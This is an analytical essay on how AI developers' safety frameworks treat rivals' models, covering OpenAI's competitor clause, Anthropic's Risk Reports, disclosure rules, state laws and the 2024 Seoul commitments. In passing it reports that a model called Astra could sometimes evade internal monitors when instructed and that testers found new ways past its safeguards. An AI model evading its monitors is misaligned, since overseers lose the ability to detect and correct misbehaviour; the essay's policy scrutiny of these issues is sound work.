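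When OpenAI justified this programme, it wrote that defenders need to find and fix flaws faster as advanced hacking abilities become more widely available. This is a relative consideration, but OpenAI used it to argue for giving vetted defenders more access, not to excuse weaker protection against everyone else.

Most of the comparisons in the system card are with GPT-5.6 Sol, and these can't show that Astra is acceptably safe. For example, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of hacking requests designed to get round a model's training, about a fifth of Sol's 41%. But if each success with Astra gave an attacker more than five times as much dangerous help as one with Sol, Astra would be the riskier model on this measure. The test also somewhat favors Astra, because OpenAI designed the requests to defeat earlier models.

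Other tests give a better idea of how strong the safeguards are. Four outside companies tried to bypass them and found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious bypass. OpenAI's own testers, who could read the model's reasoning and the filters' internal rules, found new methods. The company worked to block them but accepts that some probably remain. OpenAI also reported that Astra could sometimes evade the internal monitors when testers told it to, which weakens a safeguard against misbehavior by the model itself.

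OpenAI's case was therefore absolute in form, but the company did not say how much risk it would accept. It also published only a summary of the internal report that its Safety Advisory Group and leadership relied on. OpenAI's framework lets the group consider the risk from other companies' deployments, so outsiders can't rule out that it did so here.

When OpenAI adopted its competitor clause in 2025, Fortune reported that the company would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. With its first Critical model, OpenAI instead delayed the work and added safeguards. This is evidence against the fear that the company would invoke the clause as soon as its rules became burdensome. But it is only one case, and OpenAI had good reason to look careful after a recent public security failure.

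### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic has to discuss absolute and marginal risk together in its Risk Reports. In the first report, from February 2026, Anthropic defined marginal risk as the risk its systems add to that from other developers, and absolute risk as the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had similar models and practices.

This sense of "absolute" can be more demanding than a limit on one company's own risk. If five developers each posed an independent 0.1% risk of catastrophe, the industry's total risk would be about 0.5%. Anthropic is asking a version of "What if everyone did that?", a question Glover doubted was useful. It is more useful here because Anthropic is using it to judge whether its own practices would be good enough as an industry standard, not to decide how to act while others do something else.

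Anthropic did not call the risk high. It gave these ratings in February:

| Risk | Rating |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by an AI model in a high-stakes setting | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

With risk ratings this low, Anthropic had little need to argue that its rivals were just as dangerous. It also argued that staying at the frontier let it make safety practices easier for others to copy, inform governments about AI and put its models to especially beneficial uses. This is largely the strategic argument, and Anthropic wrote that it might become "more load-bearing" if the risks rose.

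Anthropic's ratings left out two effects that bear directly on the strategic argument. In a section on what it called acceleration dynamics, Anthropic described how its work might speed up AI development more broadly. It was also concerned about distillation, in which another developer trains a model on the outputs of Anthropic's. Anthropic called these effects "meaningful caveats" to its low ratings and acknowledged that they were hard to quantify. A full estimate of marginal risk would have to include them, since rivals might progress more slowly without Anthropic's releases.

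The August report, which covered the period up to 15 July, was less reassuring. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) says the risks from sabotage and from known chemical or biological weapons had risen, though neither above "low", out of four risks rated. The higher sabotage rating was a recent change of view, because on 25 June Anthropic (2026) had corrected the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to describe their alignment risk as "very low" instead of "low". ai.rud.is also says automated research stayed at "low", but the February rating was "very low", so that risk seems to have risen too.

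Anthropic raised its rating for known weapons after finding a failure in its own safeguards. The Next Web reports that for eleven months, Anthropic had run 133 million exchanges between its contractors and its models without its filters against biological weapons. ai.rud.is describes this as a gap that Anthropic had not noticed earlier. The failure did not give the general public an unfiltered model, but it shows that a company can be wrong about whether its safeguards are switched on. A company would carry that mistake into any comparison with a rival's safeguards, which it would know even less about.

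Anthropic was also less sure of its assessment of an unreleased model called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company's most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in ability, and that it had no plans to release the model externally. Safety may not have been the only reason. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* suggested that slow adoption of Fable 5 was also a reason to hold back a stronger model. Comparing Model 2 with rivals' public models would do little to justify it, because attackers can't choose an unreleased model over a public one. The main questions are what it might do inside Anthropic, what Anthropic's staff might do with it and whether someone could steal it.

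Mowshowitz confirms that the August report again covered both absolute and marginal risk. Anthropic rated no risk above "low", so it still did not need to justify its decision to continue by appealing to marginal risk. Williams and Freund had welcomed the reports because Anthropic could use them to signal that it considered the risk from the industry unacceptable. Anthropic did not signal this through its ratings in February or August, though METR had found the February rating for automated research inadequately supported.

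### The threshold for automated research

In August, Anthropic did not think its models had crossed its threshold for automated AI research. According to the forum post *AI hallucinating misleading information*, the company reported faster-than-linear growth in its models' abilities, but not the doubled pace of progress that its policy required. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

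Appendix A of Anthropic's policy defines a "highly capable" model as one that crosses this threshold, so the announcement could make the appendix's three scenarios relevant. The definition is awkward to apply because a doubled pace of progress describes a company or a field, not a particular model. The most natural reading is that Anthropic either has a highly capable model or expects one, and the appendix also applies if it expects one imminently.

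| Scenario | What else must be true | Evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | OpenAI rated Astra below its own High threshold for AI self-improvement, but this says little about unreleased models |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every highly capable competitor can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained | OpenAI published an extensive case for Astra, but also reported that the model was better than its predecessor at evading monitors |
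| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | The duty does not depend on the threshold |

Anthropic's announcement therefore did not by itself oblige it to delay anything. The scenario in which Anthropic has a lead comes closest to applying. Astra found and resolved about 78% of 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments, which OpenAI judged not quite good enough for its High rating. But OpenAI defines that threshold differently from Anthropic, and it rated Astra two months before Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic would also need to know what OpenAI and Google DeepMind were about to finish to have "clear evidence" of a lead, and rivals rarely share that information.

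The scenario about careful competitors is harder to satisfy because Anthropic's reviewers would have to judge each of these competitors' safeguards largely from what that company chose to publish.

Anthropic announced a training delay on 30 November. The lead scenario would require this kind of step, but the delay does not show that the scenario applies, because Anthropic can pause whenever it likes. Under the scenario, Anthropic would also have to wait until it had a strong safety argument or lost its lead, however long that took.

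The announcement that Anthropic had met the threshold more certainly affects the measures it planned to take regardless of what its rivals did, such as logging and analysing all critical development work.

### Whether anyone has used a competitor clause

No developer formally invoked a competitor clause for any of these decisions. OpenAI did not need its clause for gpt-oss, which it judged below the High threshold, and it released Astra because it considered its safeguards sufficient. Anthropic no longer has a clause of the same kind because it removed the 2024 footnote when it rewrote its policy.

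Google DeepMind is harder to assess because its reviewers can count rivals' models as ordinary evidence without invoking any clause. If a safety report cited a rival's model, that would show that the comparison had played a part, but the lack of a citation would be much weaker evidence that it hadn't, since the company has not promised to disclose such reasoning.

Several events in 2026 could have given OpenAI grounds to consider its own clause, which applies only if a rival's model is High or Critical and also lacks comparable safeguards. In April, Anthropic was so worried about the hacking abilities of its model Mythos Preview that it offered the model only to selected technology and security companies. Two days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finalising its own hacking product for a small set of partners. Mythos Preview may well have been capable enough to meet the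 first condition, but OpenAI would have struggled to establish the second, because such tightly restricted access is a strong safeguard.

Anthropic released two versions of a newer model on 1 September, the day OpenAI rated Astra Critical. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the Fable version was for general use and had additional safeguards that blocked certain biology and hacking tasks. To use its clause, OpenAI would have had to confirm that these safeguards fell short of its own commitments.

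OpenAI would have had difficulty using Anthropic's unfiltered contractor conversations to justify lowering its own safeguards. The missing filters were a clear weakness in Anthropic's protection against biological weapons, but OpenAI would also have had to show that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Only Anthropic's contractors had unfiltered access, so an attacker stopped by OpenAI's filters could not simply have gone to Anthropic instead.

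Open-weight models could meet the trigger more easily, because people can remove their safeguards. OpenAI first treated one of its models as High for hacking in February 2026. If the best open models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking, as the UK's AI Security Institute found, an open model with similar abilities should have appeared between June and September. OpenAI did not announce lower requirements for hacking in that period. On 1 September it wrote that it had strengthened its protections with each launch since February.

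By the same estimate, an open model as good at hacking as Astra would appear between January and April 2027. OpenAI could then argue much more strongly that its safeguards no longer kept this ability from attackers. It would still have to decide whether the time gap, and the skill and money needed to run such a model, made the safeguards useful enough to keep.

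## Public acknowledgment as a check on lowering safeguards

No developer has announced that it lowered its safeguards because of a rival. If one did lower them, outsiders would probably have to learn about it from the company, because they can't inspect most safeguards themselves.

### What the companies promise to disclose

OpenAI's competitor clause requires it to publicly acknowledge any adjustment to its requirements and support its claim to remain more protective than the rival. Its announcement lists the acknowledgment among the things it would do "first", which suggests that the public would hear before the safeguards changed. OpenAI would only have to disclose that its requirements were changing, since it has not promised to say how dangerous its model would then be.

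Anthropic has to make a more awkward admission. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers. If it finds that the risk from the whole industry is high, and it justifies going ahead partly on the ground that its own share is small, it must also publish an analysis that covers four things:

1. What it knows about how its current and future models and safeguards compare with those of competitors.
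2. How those comparisons entered into its assessment of the risk.
3. What benefits, if any, come from keeping its models or advancing the frontier.
4. What it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Outsiders would learn most from the second part, which should show whether the decision would still stand if a competitor improved its safeguards. The fourth part makes it harder for Anthropic to blame a collective action problem that it is doing little to solve.

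The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report before the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive it. When marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic also needs approval from the board and the Trust, which gives people outside management a veto.

But Anthropic itself decides whether these rules apply. It has to provide the four-part analysis only if it judges the industry's risk to be high, and neither of its first two reports rated any risk above "low". It also doesn't define when relying "partly" on marginal risk counts as giving it a major role.

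Google DeepMind has no equivalent rule, so its reviewers can count a rival's weak safeguards in favour of a release without telling anyone. In February 2025 the company added the aim of sharing information with governments if a model reached a dangerous capability level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. That aim would rarely cover a release that reviewers approved because of a rival's model, since they would have judged the remaining risk acceptable.

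### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies of this size.

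SB 53 also limits one use of the substitution argument. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes dangerous information only if people can already get it in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore can't claim this exclusion on the grounds that a rival's chatbot provides the same information. Anthropic made the same distinction in its 2023 policy and later removed it.

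A company could still use a competitor clause without having to publish anything under the 30-day rule. If its framework already contains the exception, it can argue that using the exception changes its safeguards but not the framework. OpenAI and Anthropic also keep the documents that satisfy the law separate from their voluntary policies, so they can change one without changing the other.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy SB 53, makes no exception for a competitor's conduct. In this May 2026 document, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk. This promise to California would still apply if OpenAI lowered its safeguards under the competitor clause in its Preparedness Framework. It also covers disasters far smaller than the Preparedness Framework's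 definition of severe harm, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident.

Rivals could still affect the result indirectly, because OpenAI doesn't quantify an "acceptable" level of risk, and its assessments may draw on market analyses and on what it learns from other deployed models. Its baseline for biological and chemical weapons is fixed, but its lowest tier for hacking covers help "equivalent to publicly available resources" without giving a date. Someone could therefore argue that a powerful model that is free to download counts as one of those resources.

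OpenAI also promises to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable, along with foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail. If the company had justified its decision by pointing to a rival's unguarded model, the obvious condition to record would be that the rival withdrew the model or added safeguards. An auditor could see from this record what the decision depended on, but OpenAI doesn't promise to publish all of it.

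From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The incident rule would probably not reveal a decision to lower safeguards, because a deliberate choice is not an incident until something goes wrong. Illinois's SB 315 may prove more useful, because it requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor with access to internal records could check whether a company had confirmed its rival's conduct before relying on it, which a reader of a public statement can't do.

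The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all signed it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office their unredacted frameworks, and any updates, within five business days of confirming them. The public may get only summaries. The AI Office therefore holds documents from several competing companies and, unlike the public or the companies themselves, could compare them if one company claimed that another was less careful.

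The Code also has a relative rule. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, requires robust protection of a model's weights unless anyone can download a better model. Substitution is plausible there, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. Google DeepMind's rule on matching other developers' security is looser, since it can apply even when no comparable model is available to download.

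### Who could act on an admission

A company that publicly acknowledged lowering its safeguards could still lower them, but others could object, and executives who expected objections might decide against it. If a company announced weaker protection against hacking, its more careful competitors could point this out to customers. Regulators could compare the announcement with the company's earlier promises, and legislators could cite it as evidence that voluntary standards were slipping.

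Staff can react sooner, and with better information. Anthropic shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, who can object if they think the public version hides something important. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns. SB 53 also protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers.

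Anthropic narrowed this check in July 2026. It had promised to show the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, but those staff now get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that it was growing and that some information relevant to the risk was too sensitive to share so widely. This is a reasonable security measure, but it means fewer people can compare what Anthropic knows with what it publishes.

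All of this depends on people learning enough, early enough, to respond. The record since 2025 gives reasons to doubt that they will.

### Late notice, or none

Anthropic publishes changes to its policy on or before the day they take effect, but it can weaken a safeguard in practice without changing the policy. It would normally disclose that in its next Risk Report. Reports can be up to six months apart, and each may describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic had weakened a safeguard on 16 July, the day after the period covered by the August report ended, it might not have had to disclose this until mid-February 2027, seven months later.

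The gap in the weapons filters on contractors' conversations took even longer to become public. According to The Next Web, it began in May 2025, and Anthropic disclosed it on 14 August 2026, about four months after it ended. Most of the delay came from Anthropic not noticing the gap, and no reporting rule can make a company disclose what it doesn't know. In his review of the August report, Zvi Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for volunteering the information. He had expected mistakes at least as bad, but had not expected the company to disclose them publicly.

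A company can also avoid giving notice by deciding that its promise doesn't apply. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card, the safety report it usually published with a major model. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get a system card because it was not a frontier model. The next day, in the announcement that introduced the competitor clause, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". The announcement listed six earlier examples, including GPT-4o, which GPT-4.1 outperformed at coding.

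OpenAI gave a fuller reply in May, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said that the model introduced no new ways of interacting with it and was not more intelligent than o3, so it raised different safety considerations from a frontier model. If o3 was the more dangerous model, the system card OpenAI had published for it in April gave some indirect assurance about GPT-4.1. OpenAI also began publishing test results for several models, including GPT-4.1, on a public web page, so critics had some effect, though only a month after the release.

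The episode shows that the effect of a commitment depends heavily on who defines its terms. OpenAI decided what counted as a frontier model, and it would also decide whether accepting weaker safeguards because of a rival's model counted as an "adjustment" under the competitor clause. The episode did not involve that clause, however, and there is no sign that GPT-4.1 was dangerous.

SB 53 removes some of this discretion by requiring developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model. The law defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer that trained a very capable model with less computing power would not have to publish a report under this rule.

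### Evidence that stays inside the company

On 5 November 2026, METR published two reviews that tested what disclosure can achieve when a company cooperates. They concerned Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research rather than a lowered safeguard, but outsiders still had to rely on the company's account of facts that only it could see.

METR's staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, held about fifteen interviews, and read the private version of the August Risk Report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". This factor mattered because the company had set its threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be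 too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement left out how close the company thought it was, though nothing in the statement was false. METR could correct this because it had seen both versions, but the correction came twelve weeks after the Risk Report, so a reader in August could not have known that anything needed correcting.

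METR could not show the public most of its reasons for concluding that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The main evidence left for readers was a set of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Using the scores alone, a reader could argue either that Anthropic was nowhere near its threshold or that it had passed it long ago.

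Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Brinsa notes that METR recorded this reasoning without endorsing it. The concern about helping other laboratories go faster is hard to dismiss for anyone who worries about a race, since publishing such details could do more harm than leaving readers unsure. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in withholding information that would help a rival, so an outsider can't tell which reason decided a particular redaction.

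Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them in exchange for getting the report. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. Legislators could then examine it without giving it to Anthropic's competitors.

The number of redactions is a poor measure of openness. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any of it and did neither, but they worked only from the company's internal version of the report and had seen much less that Anthropic might want to remove. Earlier in the year, METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic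 had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions in the February report, but that report still relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see.

Outside reviewers also depend on the company's goodwill. Halfway through the autumn assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. This gives reviewers a reason to soften their criticism, although METR did publish its own.

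Its findings may have had some effect. In the first week of November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. The day after METR published, Ajeya Cotra concluded from the public version that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra works at METR but was writing for herself and had not seen the redacted evidence. Four days later Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, though the timing doesn't prove that outside pressure was responsible. Investors can also sue over misleading statements in such a filing, which gave Anthropic a stronger reason to be careful than its voluntary policy did.

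The announcement may mean that the next Risk Report, due by mid-February, needs a full external review. Anthropic must obtain one for any report that covers a model past this threshold and redacts so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. The next report could easily meet both conditions, given what Anthropic withheld in November. The reviewer would also have to publish an opinion on whether the redactions were justified.

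### What a company can say about its rivals

METR was examining evidence that Anthropic owned, but a company that relies on a competitor clause has to produce evidence about another company, and may be unable to publish the most convincing part. Suppose OpenAI finds a reliable way around a rival's filters against biological weapons. The method would be good evidence that the rival lacks comparable safeguards, but publishing it would help attackers. Even saying only that the rival's filters are weak would show attackers which model to target. If OpenAI learned of the weakness from a government or under a confidentiality agreement, it might not be allowed to say even that.

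OpenAI could instead show the evidence to the rival, a regulator and an outside evaluator, and publish the evaluator's verdict. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already taken part in an outside assessment of the risk from AI agents inside their own companies, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, none of them had withheld further information that was important to its conclusions. But all four had agreed to take part, and a careless developer might refuse.

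Rivals could also use OpenAI's acknowledgment to justify lowering their own safeguards. Suppose a careless company builds a powerful hacking model and keeps it for its own staff. OpenAI's clause could apply, but Google DeepMind's reviewers couldn't cite that model as a public alternative. If OpenAI responded by weakening the safeguards on a similar model that it sells, the reviewers could cite OpenAI's model and its official statement that the protections had become weaker. OpenAI's own condition on overall risk ought to prevent it from weakening those safeguards, but OpenAI would decide whether the condition was met.

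If OpenAI announced that it had lowered its requirements, Anthropic could also use the announcement as evidence that not every competitor was careful, and therefore that Anthropic had no duty to match the careful ones.

Secrecy would avoid some of these reactions, but it would also hide the decision from regulators and the public. A better remedy would be for the company to announce both the change and what the rival would have to do before the company restored the safeguard. Competitors could then treat the lower level as temporary, and outsiders could check whether the company restored the safeguard once the rival met those conditions. OpenAI has not promised to announce such conditions.

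## Whether the clauses are compatible with the 2024 Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Each promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model whose risk it could not keep below them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed before they adopted their current provisions on rivals. Whether those provisions are compatible with the commitments depends mostly on what the thresholds measure.

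### What the companies promised

The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments, which are voluntary. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the other signatories included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai. Nvidia, Magic AI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025), bringing the number of signatories to twenty.

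The British government hosts the official text, and an archive of AI policy documents has a copy, AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). These paragraphs matter most for the competitor clauses:

- Under paragraph II, a company sets thresholds at which severe risks "posed by a model or system" would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. It explains how it chose them and gives specific examples of intolerable situations.
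- Under paragraph III, it explains how its safeguards will keep risks within those thresholds.
- Under paragraph IV, it sets out explicit processes for developing and deploying models further only if it judges that "residual risks would stay below the thresholds". In the extreme, if safeguards cannot achieve this, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The companies did not agree on shared thresholds, so each chooses its own until governments settle on shared ones. When the summit closed, 27 countries agreed to work on these, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*.

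### Two readings of "threshold"

On a strict reading of the Seoul commitments, a threshold limits the model's own risk, so a rival's conduct cannot change it. On a permissive reading, companies define their own thresholds and may base them on the risk their models add beyond that of models rivals already offer.

Suppose a company sets its limit at a 0.1% chance per year of a catastrophe involving its model, and its safeguards keep the chance at 0.08%. A rival then releases a similar model without safeguards, and the company relaxes its own. That chance rises to 0.3%, but 0.25 percentage points of it come from attackers who would otherwise have used the rival's model to cause a catastrophe. On the strict reading, the company is at three times its limit and must restore the safeguards or withdraw the model. On the permissive reading, its model adds only 0.05 percentage points, so the company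 can keep it deployed with the relaxed safeguards.

Supporters of either reading can find words in the text to rely on, sometimes the same words.

| Words in the commitments | Strict reading | Permissive reading |
|---|---|---|
| Risks "posed by a model or system" | The company must assess its own model, not the total risk in the world | If an attack would have happened anyway, the model arguably does not pose that risk |
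| "pre-defined thresholds" | A company cannot move a threshold after a rival's release | A company can decide in advance to measure added risk |
| Thresholds can use "deployment contexts and/or other relevant risk factors" | The context is how the company offers its model, and to whom | Rivals' models are part of the context |
| Approaches "may evolve in the future" | The stated reason is the evolving science, not competition | Paragraph IV is one of the approaches that may evolve |

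The last row is the hardest to reconcile with the strict reading. The companies described paragraphs I to VIII as their "approaches" to three broad outcomes, and said they could change these approaches if they publicly explained why. The promise not to deploy is in paragraph IV, so a company could argue that it may revise that promise too. But in paragraph VI they also promised to adhere to "the commitments outlined in I-V", which would mean little if each company could drop them at will.

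Remarks from the time of signing mostly support the strict reading. The UK government announced that companies had committed not to develop or deploy models "if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated". The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed a promise to halt models that present extreme risks until companies can make them safe. Beth Barnes of METR called the thresholds "red lines". In the UK government's press release, none of the three companies' representatives mentioned an exception for rivals, though Anna Makanju of OpenAI praised the "emphasis on refining approaches alongside the science".

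The permissive reading also has professional support. The law firm Freshfields understood the thresholds to be those that each company itself would deem intolerable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, considers safety frameworks especially valuable where a model "creates heightened marginal risk" rather than working about as well as existing tools. However, the forum was explaining which kinds of danger belong in a framework, not how much risk a company may accept once a model is dangerous.

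A practical argument also supports the permissive reading. If every attacker would move to a rival's model, withdrawing a model prevents no attacks, and it is hard to see why the two governments would have wanted it withdrawn. The best reply is that the signatories are one another's rivals. They made the same promise at the same time, which ought to have reassured each of them that the others would hold back too, but it can't if each may cite the others' failures.

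Even if companies were free to choose thresholds based on added risk, these three have not clearly done so. They mostly define their thresholds by what a model can do, and any baseline they state is fixed, such as the tools of 2021 or 2023. Safeguards don't change what a model can do, so applying paragraph IV also requires a limit on the risk that remains after safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe that limit only in words such as "sufficiently minimize" and "acceptable level", and they let rivals' models count in judging whether the remaining risk is within it.

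### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI may use its competitor clause only if it judges that weaker safeguards would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". That condition concerns the total risk in the world, so OpenAI could satisfy it while the risk from its own model rose well above what it used to accept. On the strict reading, using the clause would then break the Seoul promise. Using it would not break the promise if the weaker safeguards still kept the model's own risk below the threshold, but OpenAI does not require this.

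On the permissive reading, the clause is fairly easily compatible with the commitments, because the condition on overall risk works as a limit on added risk and OpenAI wrote it down in advance. OpenAI would also publicly acknowledge any adjustment, in keeping with the Seoul promise to be open about changes. But the signatories agreed that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", which is difficult when OpenAI does not quantify "meaningfully".

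OpenAI could settle the matter in the framework rewrite that Constantin reported in August by stating a limit on the model's own risk that applies even when OpenAI uses the clause. The separate framework it published in May to meet its legal duties already makes such a promise, with no exception for rivals.

### Google DeepMind's comparisons

Google DeepMind lets its reviewers consider other public models when they decide whether the residual risk of misuse is acceptable. On the strict reading of the Seoul commitments, a release complies only if the safeguards would have been good enough without the comparison. On the permissive reading, the comparison is legitimate because it estimates added risk.

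The rule that lets the company match other developers' security is harder to defend on either reading. Matching them doesn't show that the model's own risk is below a threshold. It also doesn't show that the added risk is small, because thieves gain a second target.

The security rule also matters more than its place in the framework suggests, because it is the only condition on further development of a model that attackers could misuse. The Seoul promise covers development as well as deployment, but Google DeepMind requires its safeguards against misuse to bring the risk to an acceptable level only before an external release. Another company's weak security could therefore be enough to let Google DeepMind keep developing a model that has crossed one of its most serious thresholds.

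Google DeepMind can also waive the recommended security if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. This exception doesn't depend on what rivals do, but it is hard to reconcile with a promise to keep risk below a threshold, because the signatories made no allowance for large benefits.

Google DeepMind's general defence is that some safeguards do little good unless the whole industry adopts them. Its *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) calls the Seoul commitments an important step towards such a collective effort. This defence is a good reason to want every developer to sign, but on a strict reading of the commitments it doesn't excuse a signatory, because each signatory's threshold concerns only its own model.

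Google DeepMind's rules on deploying models that could automate AI research fit the strict reading better, because reviewers applying them do not consider rivals' models. But the rules still need a limit that an outsider could check, and the company concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique that shares the policy's name, also objects that the framework relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

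### Anthropic's version 3

Anthropic's earlier promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards matched the Seoul text closely. In February 2026 the company replaced that promise with recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

Version 3.4 largely satisfies paragraph II because it still has capability thresholds, with examples and explanations, but paragraph IV is a problem. Anthropic is required to delay a model only if it has a clear lead or its competitors are careful. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead, and Anthropic explains whether the benefits justify the risks. Weighing risks against benefits differs from stopping at a threshold because a large enough benefit can justify any risk.

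On the strict reading, the policy lacks the process that Anthropic promised in Seoul. It may not meet the commitments on the permissive reading either. Anthropic could have limited how much it adds to the risk from other developers, but it didn't. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on marginal risk, but they could accept an increase of any size.

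Anthropic's best defence is the provision that approaches may evolve. It published its new policy and gave its reasons, as the signatories had agreed to do. Some of those reasons are scientific, particularly the difficulty of testing whether a model has crossed a threshold, and these fit the provision well. The argument about rivals fits it less well. Anthropic says that careful developers who stop may lose their ability to do safety research, but the companies agreed to manage the risks of "their frontier AI models and systems", not to reduce the industry's total risk by staying in the lead.

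Anthropic's policy omits the promise not to deploy a model whose risk is intolerable, but Anthropic remains a signatory and could keep the promise without repeating it there. It rated none of its risks above "low" in February or August, so by its own assessment it has not deployed such a model.

The question became more practical in November, when Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. For AI this advanced, Anthropic plans many safeguards but says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about safety. Its Risk Reports must discuss whether it has crossed each threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the standard it recommends to the industry. The report due by mid-February could therefore give outsiders their best evidence yet on this question. If Anthropic reported that it had crossed a threshold, fell short of the corresponding standard and would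 continue anyway, that decision would be hard to reconcile with the strict reading.

Version 3.4 doesn't mention the Seoul commitments, and neither host government appears to have said publicly whether the new policy satisfies them. Critics have mostly held Anthropic to its own earlier promise instead. Williams and Freund, who came to support the change, thought a company should admit its limits rather than maintain promises it would not honour. That supports choosing the new policy over a hollow promise, but Anthropic could have been equally honest about whether it still considered itself bound by the Seoul text.

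### The Paris deadline and after

The companies had promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Google DeepMind published its second version six days earlier, and Anthropic and OpenAI already had frameworks. But the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of the promise. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all adopted exceptions tied to rivals' conduct since Seoul, but only Anthropic's 2024 footnote existed by then, so this finding is weak evidence about whether the current clauses comply.

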